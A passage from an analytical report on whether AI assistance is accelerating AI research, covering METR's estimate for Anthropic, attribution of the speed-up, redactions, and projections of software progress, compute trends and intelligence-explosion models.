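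Ruling out training compute still leaves several possible causes besides AI. Anthropic could have hired more researchers, spent more compute on experiments, or made an important discovery. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

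METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If that is right, AI contributes about 10.8 of the extra 13.5 points a year. Without AI, Anthropic would gain 17.7 points a year instead of 28.5, so AI would be making progress about 1.6 times as fast.

METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. A passage in a forum thread started by andsoitis, apparently quoting Anthropic's account of a new model in April 2026, likewise attributes the gains to "specific human research advances made without meaningful assistance" from existing models. If that is right, AI's contribution may have grown quickly even though the total rate looks constant. Suppose AI caused 20% of the extra progress at first and 80% a year later. Its contribution would have risen from 2.7 to 10.8 points a year while that of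 other causes fell by the same amount, and a chart of scores would show only one increase in slope.

Staff surveys are a poor way to determine AI's share. In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

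Faster individual work also doesn't speed up the company in proportion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making labour four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. If the same relationship holds at other levels, a 12-fold gain would make progress about 2.7 times as fast, more than METR measured. Employees would need to be a little over three times as productive to account for AI's estimated contribution, a 1.6-fold speedup.

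That is plausible, though well above Redwood Research's spring 2026 guess of about 1.55 times. Kwa (2026) argues for a higher figure. He starts from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day and calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made each researcher more than twice as productive. His argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of it, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

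### Bottlenecks and redactions

METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the view that compute for experiments already holds research back severely. If it did, a large increase in AI labour should have added little. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Researchers also told METR that AI still contributes mainly as an assistant, so the effect of a much larger, autonomous AI workforce remains untested.

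Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks.

The algorithmic estimates would be especially useful. Unlike the published scores alone, they could show whether Anthropic needs less and less compute to reach a fixed capability, or whether each efficiency gain now brings more AECI points than before.

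Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

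Possible conflicts of interest also affect how far to trust the result. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Still, METR had far better access than anyone else outside the company, and it published the weaknesses of its estimate alongside the headline result.

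### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had already published several estimates of its own. Its August risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, concluded that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its safety policy, Anthropic uses a factor of 2 as a threshold for dramatic acceleration.

METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but accepted that the true figure could exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

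The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either figure, so describing the result as "not yet 2" was misleadingly precise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

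In September, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. It reported about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The figures 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are better treated as repeated estimates of the same year's rate than as evidence that the rate rose within two months. The first is a lower limit, the last has a wide interval, and each new estimate can use models that were unavailable for the one before.

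### Evidence from outside the index

A real acceleration in AI research should eventually show up in other measures. Anthropic tests how well a model can substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. Model 2's score is a clear improvement, but the drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 shows that the test doesn't simply follow the general rate of progress.

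Naam, by contrast, sees the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. These tasks are closer than AECI's well-specified ones to the work that matters for self-improvement, so his reading is a serious objection to treating Anthropic's scores as proof of a stronger loop. But the data come from a different company, and scores on very hard tasks can stay almost level while capability rises steadily, because models still fail most of them.

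Counts of discoveries avoid some of the problems with benchmarks. A discovery has to be new, so training on old test questions can't produce it. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, one of METR's less formal research notes, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examine public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. The records for algorithms are the most relevant to the feedback loop, since a faster flow of useful algorithms could raise algorithmic efficiency.

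Such counts can mislead too. AI could first find many easy results that people hadn't bothered to look for, which would look like a lasting acceleration until they ran out. A company may also keep its most valuable algorithms secret, so the rate of public discoveries could stay the same while research inside the company sped up.

### What 1.9 means for software progress

If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software has to account for the whole increase. The baseline growth of 4.5x a year for compute and 3x for software corresponds to logarithmic rates of 1.50 and 1.10, which total 2.60. Multiplying that total by 1.9 gives 4.94, and subtracting 1.50 for compute leaves 3.44 for software, 3.1 times its old logarithmic rate. Software would then be improving by e^3.44, or about 31x a year.

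The table repeats the calculation for other accelerations, and for a baseline in which software already improved 10x a year.

| Acceleration in AECI | New software progress, from 3x a year | New software progress, from 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.9x | 15x |
| 1.4 | 8.5x | 46x |
| 1.9 | 31x | 310x |
| 2.8 | 320x | 9,500x |

A software gain of 9,500x in a year is hard to believe. If the acceleration were really 2.8, a likelier explanation would be that software had previously been improving much less than 10x a year, or that the relation between effective compute and AECI had become steeper. Even a gain of 310x is reason to suspect one of these. The conversion assumes that the relation stayed fixed, which is part of what the record is being used to test. It also uses industry-wide growth rates because Anthropic's own are secret.

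METR guesses that AI's share of the increase is 80%. Other causes would then have raised software progress from 3x to about 4.8x a year, and AI would have raised it from there to 31x. If growth has already settled at its new level, a feedback strength (G) of about 0.4 is needed to make the total rate 1.6 times as high. With the acceleration of 1.4 found across all developers and the same 80% share, G would be about 0.2. Both values are well below the threshold.

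But growth may not have settled. A loop only slightly above the threshold would also have been too slow to produce this increase by itself. In the earlier example with G = 1.2 and a first doubling of eight months, software progress takes about three years to become 2.5 times as fast. The near-doubling of the total rate within one year more likely came from a rapid rise in AI's contribution to research, along with the other causes. Later growth depends on whether that contribution keeps rising.

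### Why one year cannot separate a step from a rising rate

Suppose a company's models had been gaining 15 points a year and then gained 28.5 points over the next 12 months, which is 1.9 times as much. The rate may have stepped up to 28.5 at the start of the year and stayed there. It may also have started at 15 and risen steadily. To add 13.5 extra points over the year, a steadily rising rate has to reach 42 by the end of it. With t in years, the total gain in each case is

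step: 28.5 × t

rising rate: 15 × t + 13.5 × t²

The difference between them is 13.5 × t × (t − 1), which is zero after exactly one year. The table also includes a one-time jump of 13.5 points near the start, after which growth continues at its old rate.

| Months since the break | Old trend | One-time jump | Step to a higher rate | Steadily rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 21.0 | 14.3 | 10.9 |
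| 12 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 18 | 22.5 | 36.0 | 42.8 | 52.9 |
| 24 | 30.0 | 43.5 | 57.0 | 84.0 |

At six months, the step and the rising rate differ by only about 3 points, which a few faulty benchmark questions could account for. The difference grows to 10 points at 18 months and 27 at 24. If Anthropic's trend broke in October 2025, METR made its measurement almost exactly when the two paths cross. The evidence should be much better by April 2027 if someone outside the company can still see the scores of unreleased models and the benchmarks still have difficult questions left.

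The rate was about 8 points a year before April 2024, about 15 afterwards, and 28.5 at Anthropic since October 2025. These figures don't establish that the rate nearly doubled twice in 18 months, because the first two describe the best public models from any company, while the last includes one company's unreleased models. The two breaks in the record probably also had different causes. Reasoning models explain much of the first, and there is no reason to expect an equally important new method every 18 months.

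Even a growth rate that is still rising in 2027 wouldn't prove that the acceleration can sustain itself, because growth also takes several years to settle when feedback is below the threshold. In the earlier example with G = 0.5, the logarithmic growth rate of software rises by 0.29, 0.45, 0.21 and 0.10 in successive years, so after the second year each increase is about half the one before. If feedback is below the threshold and AI's role in research has stopped expanding, the increases should shrink in this way. If the increases stay the same or grow while people and chips increase no faster than before, feedback is either above the threshold or still getting stronger.

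## Projecting forward under each answer

Three more years of scores should show whether the faster pace lasts, keeps rising or fades. A forecaster can work out in advance what scores each path would produce and what else could produce the same scores.

### Three years from one starting point

Suppose AI assistance has doubled the pace of software progress, so that algorithmic efficiency grew 9x over the past year while training compute grew 4.5x. Effective compute then grew 40.5x, which is a gain of 24 ECI points at 6.5 points per factor of e. If the old pace was 15 points a year, METR's estimate for all developers implies 21 points and its estimate for Anthropic implies 28.5, so 24 falls between them.

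The projections set effective compute at 1 and the ECI at 170, a round number chosen for convenience. Training compute keeps growing 4.5x a year and the capability relation stays fixed. Only software progress differs:

- If the slope alone has changed, software keeps improving 9x a year. This requires a steady feedback strength of about 0.5, with outside research inputs still growing.
- If growth keeps accelerating, the logarithmic growth rate of software rises by a quarter each year. Software improves 16x, then 31x, then 73x.
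- If the speed-up fades, half of the remaining extra growth disappears each year. Software improves 5.2x, then 3.9x, then 3.4x, on its way back to 3x.

| Year | Slope change: effective compute | ECI | Acceleration: effective compute | ECI | Fading: effective compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 170 | 1 | 170 | 1 | 170 |
| 1 | 40.5 | 194 | 70 | 198 | 23 | 190 |
| 2 | 1,640 | 218 | 9,800 | 230 | 415 | 209 |
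| 3 | 66,000 | 242 | 3.2 million | 267 | 6,400 | 227 |

After one year, neighbouring paths are only about 4 points apart. After three years, the accelerating path is 25 points ahead of the slope-change path, or about a year of progress at the slope-change pace. Yearly gains are a better guide than totals to which path capability is following. They stay at 24 points after a slope change, rise from 28 to 38 under acceleration, and fall from 20 to 18 if the speed-up fades.

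The rise of a quarter a year is an invented figure, and it is mild compared with what the growth equation can produce. With G = 1.2 and β = 1, efficiency would become infinite in under two and a half years from this starting pace, even with outside inputs fixed. The ECI figures also depend on the capability relation. At 4 points per factor of e, the three-year gains would be 44 points for the slope change, 60 for acceleration and 35 for fading, so the paths would take longer to separate.

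### What a compute slowdown could hide

All three projections assume that companies can keep multiplying training compute by 4.5 each year. If a shortage of power, capital or chips cut that to 2x, models would gain about 5 fewer ECI points a year. To make up the loss, the yearly software multiplier would have to be 2.25 times as large (4.5/2). Software that had been improving 3x a year would have to improve 6.75x, which is 1.7 times as fast on a log scale. Software that had been improving 9x a year would have to improve about 20x, which is 1.4 times as fast.

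AI could therefore speed up software research by 70% while the ECI stayed on its previous trend line. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that AI assistance had no effect.

A slowdown in compute growth could also make one path look like another. In the slope-change projection, compute growth of 2x would reduce the yearly gain from 24 points to 19, close to the fading path's gains of 20, 19 and 18. In the accelerating projection, compute growth of 2.6x in the first year and 1.3x in the second would hold the gain at exactly 24 points, the same as in the slope-change projection. Estimates of how much compute it takes to match an older model would distinguish the paths.

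The offset may have to be larger than 2.25 times because models trained with less compute are also worse at research. With G at 0.5, this effect could eventually double the loss to more than 10 points a year. A shortage of chips for experiments would reduce software progress further.

### Is compute growth slowing?

Published estimates don't yet show a slowdown. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute for frontier language models was growing 5x a year. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, so a slowdown could begin some time before outsiders noticed.

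Growth in training compute might slow if investment grows more slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5x a year and investment in hardware about 2.5x. If investment grew by only a third each year, training compute would grow 2x a year. If investment stopped growing, better hardware would still increase training compute 1.5x a year.

A milder slowdown looks likely even if investment holds up. Longer training runs have contributed about 1.4x a year to the growth in training compute, and Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI projection that runs will stop getting longer by around 2027. Without that contribution, training compute would grow 3.2x a year instead of 4.5x, which is about as fast as the world's stock of AI computing power is growing. Models would then gain about 2 fewer ECI points a year.

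There are also signs of resistance to new construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers have cancelled American data-centre projects worth $85 billion over three years. They also cite the economist Basil Halperin's argument that AI investment could "run out of GDP" if the economy doesn't grow fast enough to pay for it. Genewein and colleagues, however, think the present pace could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, citing investment in energy and gigawatt-scale data centres.

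### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The three projections start from AI that assists researchers. In an August 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated what might happen after full automation. They used a scenario that interviewers had earlier given five company researchers, in which 30 copies of each employee work at 30 times human speed, so research labour rises 900-fold. Compute stays fixed, and people never pause the process to check safety or legal risk.

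The simulation repeats one step. Software doubles, which gives the company the equivalent of twice as many AI researchers. Those researchers then produce the next doubling, which takes

old doubling time × 2^(p(1/G − 1))

G is feedback strength, which Davidson and Houlden call the returns to software research. Their version already accounts for labour's limited weight in research. Doubling parallel research labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. If G is 1.2 and p is 0.3, the next doubling takes about 97% as long as the last.

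They drew values for four inputs at random from wide ranges and ran the model many times.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Feedback strength at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden define a year of progress as the recent yearly gain from software and compute combined, and assume each contributes half. With compute fixed, three years of progress within one year therefore requires six years' worth of software gains. Their simulation gives a 57% chance of at least three years of progress within one year and an 18% chance of at least ten, which they round to 60% and 20%.

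They equate one year of progress with a tenfold increase in effective compute. Three years of progress is then a 1,000-fold increase, or about 45 ECI points at 6.5 points per factor of e. Even the last year of the accelerating projection above adds only 38 points.

### How much the results depend on the initial speed-up

A simple calculation shows which input matters most. Suppose software progress jumps once and then stays at its new speed. Fitting three years of total progress into one year requires a sixfold jump, and ten years requires a twentyfold jump. The next table compares the simulation with the chance that a draw from the 2x to 32x range is large enough. (The range is log-uniform, so 2x to 4x is as likely as 16x to 32x.)

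| Progress | Simulation | Single jump, then constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the odds, because runs that speed up after the jump roughly balance runs that slow down. The 60% and 20% figures therefore come mostly from the assumed initial speed-up. Further acceleration matters much more for the chance of a burst lasting a few months.

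The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. Davidson and Houlden draw on the five interviewed researchers, whose direct answers imply 10x faster software progress but whose estimates for separate sources of speed-up imply 28x. A simple economic model gives 15x by multiplying a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers by a factor of 5.5 from having each think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x, partly because earlier AI systems might already have made the easiest improvements. Halving every value in the range would cut the chance of three years of progress in one year from 60% to 35% in the single-jump calculation.

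The estimate of G starts at 1.4, from past research on computer vision. Davidson and Houlden double it to 2.8 because better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should have worsened by 2030. Removing either upward adjustment would put the median below 1, and removing the last two downward ones would put it at 3.

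In one variant of the model, the company spends some of its efficiency gains on shortening training runs, which barely changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, though Davidson and Houlden attribute this to the higher feedback strength and more distant limits they assumed for that variant.

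### How acceleration ends

Growth can continue after it stops accelerating. If a cycle of research and training can't get any shorter, growth may settle at a fast exponential rate, as Ord describes. A ceiling on software would eventually end growth as well, though Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how much progress is possible before reaching it.

Davidson and Houlden model such a limit by lowering G by the same amount each time software doubles, until G reaches zero at the limit. If G starts above 1, progress speeds up at first. Once G falls below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. On a logarithmic axis, software follows an S-curve that bends upwards, then bends downwards and levels off.

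The acceleration ends once a fraction 1 − 1/G of the distance has been covered, where G is its starting value. The next table uses the median distance of 11 years, which corresponds to 88 doublings if software has recently doubled every three months.

| G at the start | Progress made before growth slows | Peak pace, relative to the pace just after the initial jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | 1x |
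| 1.2 | 1.8 years' worth | 1.3x |
| 2.4 | 6.4 years' worth | 55x |

At the median, nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump, and the loop adds only about 30%. If G starts twice as high, the loop becomes the main source of speed.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that developers train the first fully automated researcher with 10²⁸ FLOP, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would therefore allow a 10,000-fold improvement, which they widen to a range of 100 to a million. They then multiply this by another 10,000 to 10 billion for better data, better learning algorithms and closer coordination than people can manage. The largest gain they found in the historical record was about a hundredfold over three years, far less than their estimate allows.

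The approach to the ceiling is just as uncertain. In the standard equation for an S-curve, which Ord gives as an example, growth is still at 90% of its original rate when the quantity reaches a tenth of its maximum. In Davidson and Houlden's model, G has fallen by more than 90% by that point. They acknowledge that returns could worsen much sooner than they assume, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit. In the second case, the acceleration would last much longer.

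### Slower loops through chips and revenue

Fixed compute is a cautious assumption, since AI could also help produce more compute. According to Ord, AI could design better chips for existing manufacturing processes, or develop new processes and tools for making chips. Both loops are slower than the software loop because, as Chan and colleagues note, they usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction, though a new chip design for an existing factory should arrive sooner than a new factory.

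If AI doubled the pace of hardware progress, from 1.5x to 2.25x a year, and spending grew at the same rate as before, models would gain another 2.6 ECI points a year. Doubling the pace of software progress, from 3x to 9x a year, would add about 7. Within three years, the hardware loop would probably add less than 2.6 points a year, because many of the better chips would still be in design or production. Over a decade it could matter more, particularly if software approached its limits first.

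The revenue loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips, is already operating at individual companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about 3x a year, and faster at some, including Anthropic. If a company spent a constant share of its revenue on training hardware, and a dollar bought 1.5 times as much computing power each year, its training compute would grow 4.5x a year. Revenue growth could therefore sustain the compute trend in the projections even if software progress did not accelerate.

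Outside investors provide most of the money that AI companies spend, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Spending could therefore fall before revenue does if investors lose confidence, or continue through weak sales if they don't. The wider economy has provided little extra support so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three.

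### When hardware predicts less

Training compute grows 91-fold over three years in all three projections, but the ECI rises by 57 points on the old trend, 72 after the slope change and 97 under the acceleration. A forecaster who knew exactly how many chips each company owned would still face a 40-point range. Training compute accounts for 58% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute on the old trend, 41% after the slope change, and 26% by the third year of the acceleration.

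Spending also becomes a weaker guide to capability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in three years. Organizations with small budgets could then buy capabilities that only the largest companies can afford now.

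This creates a problem for laws that set thresholds in training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The next table shows how much the meaning of that number would change in three years.

| Path | Compute needed under today's methods to match a new 10²⁵ FLOP model | Compute then needed to match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model |
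|---|---|---|
| Slope change | 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Acceleration | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Fading | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP |

After the slope change, a new model just below the threshold would score about 43 ECI points higher than one trained with the same compute today. A developer could match today's threshold model with less than a five-hundredth of the compute, and the new model would fall well outside the default rule. These figures assume that new methods help equally at every scale. If the best methods work mainly in very large training runs, the threshold would become a poor guide to capability more slowly.

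The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold would still cover the largest models, because frontier training compute keeps growing. It would be less useful for identifying every model above a fixed level of danger. The Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold and to designate models below it, but regulators would need capability measurements to know when to do so.

### The AI Futures Project and surveyed researchers

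*AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. According to Forethought, it relies less than Davidson and Houlden do on estimated returns to research, and more on how long people would need to build superhuman AI without help from AI. The forecasters then estimate how much each new kind of system would speed up that work. They expect a superhuman coder to make software progress about 5 times as fast, and a superhuman AI researcher to make it 417 times as fast.

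A stage that would take people five years takes one year at 5x, and one that would take them twenty years takes less than three weeks at 417x. The growth rate rises because each milestone brings a larger multiplier, so this is a forecast of a change in shape. The forecast depends heavily on the multipliers. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate a 20% chance, under their own model, of an explosion faster than the scenario's median.

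Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. Such an acceleration would raise growth from a baseline of 13.5x a year to about 2,500x a year. Even the accelerating projection reaches only 2.2 times the baseline rate in its third year, so someone could reject the threefold acceleration and still expect a change of shape. The survey also predates METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

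Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished running experiments from coming up with good research ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

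Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies see unreleased systems and have watched earlier objections fail. Their employers also have a commercial reason to promise rapid progress, and some researchers joined because they already believed in it. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards scepticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation.

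The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The wording also makes it hard to tell whether participants expected a change in slope or in shape. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process in which AI builds better AI faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". Effective compute already grows exponentially, and would continue to do so if only the slope changed. A researcher who expected a steeper straight line and one who expected a curve that bends upward could both have accepted that definition.
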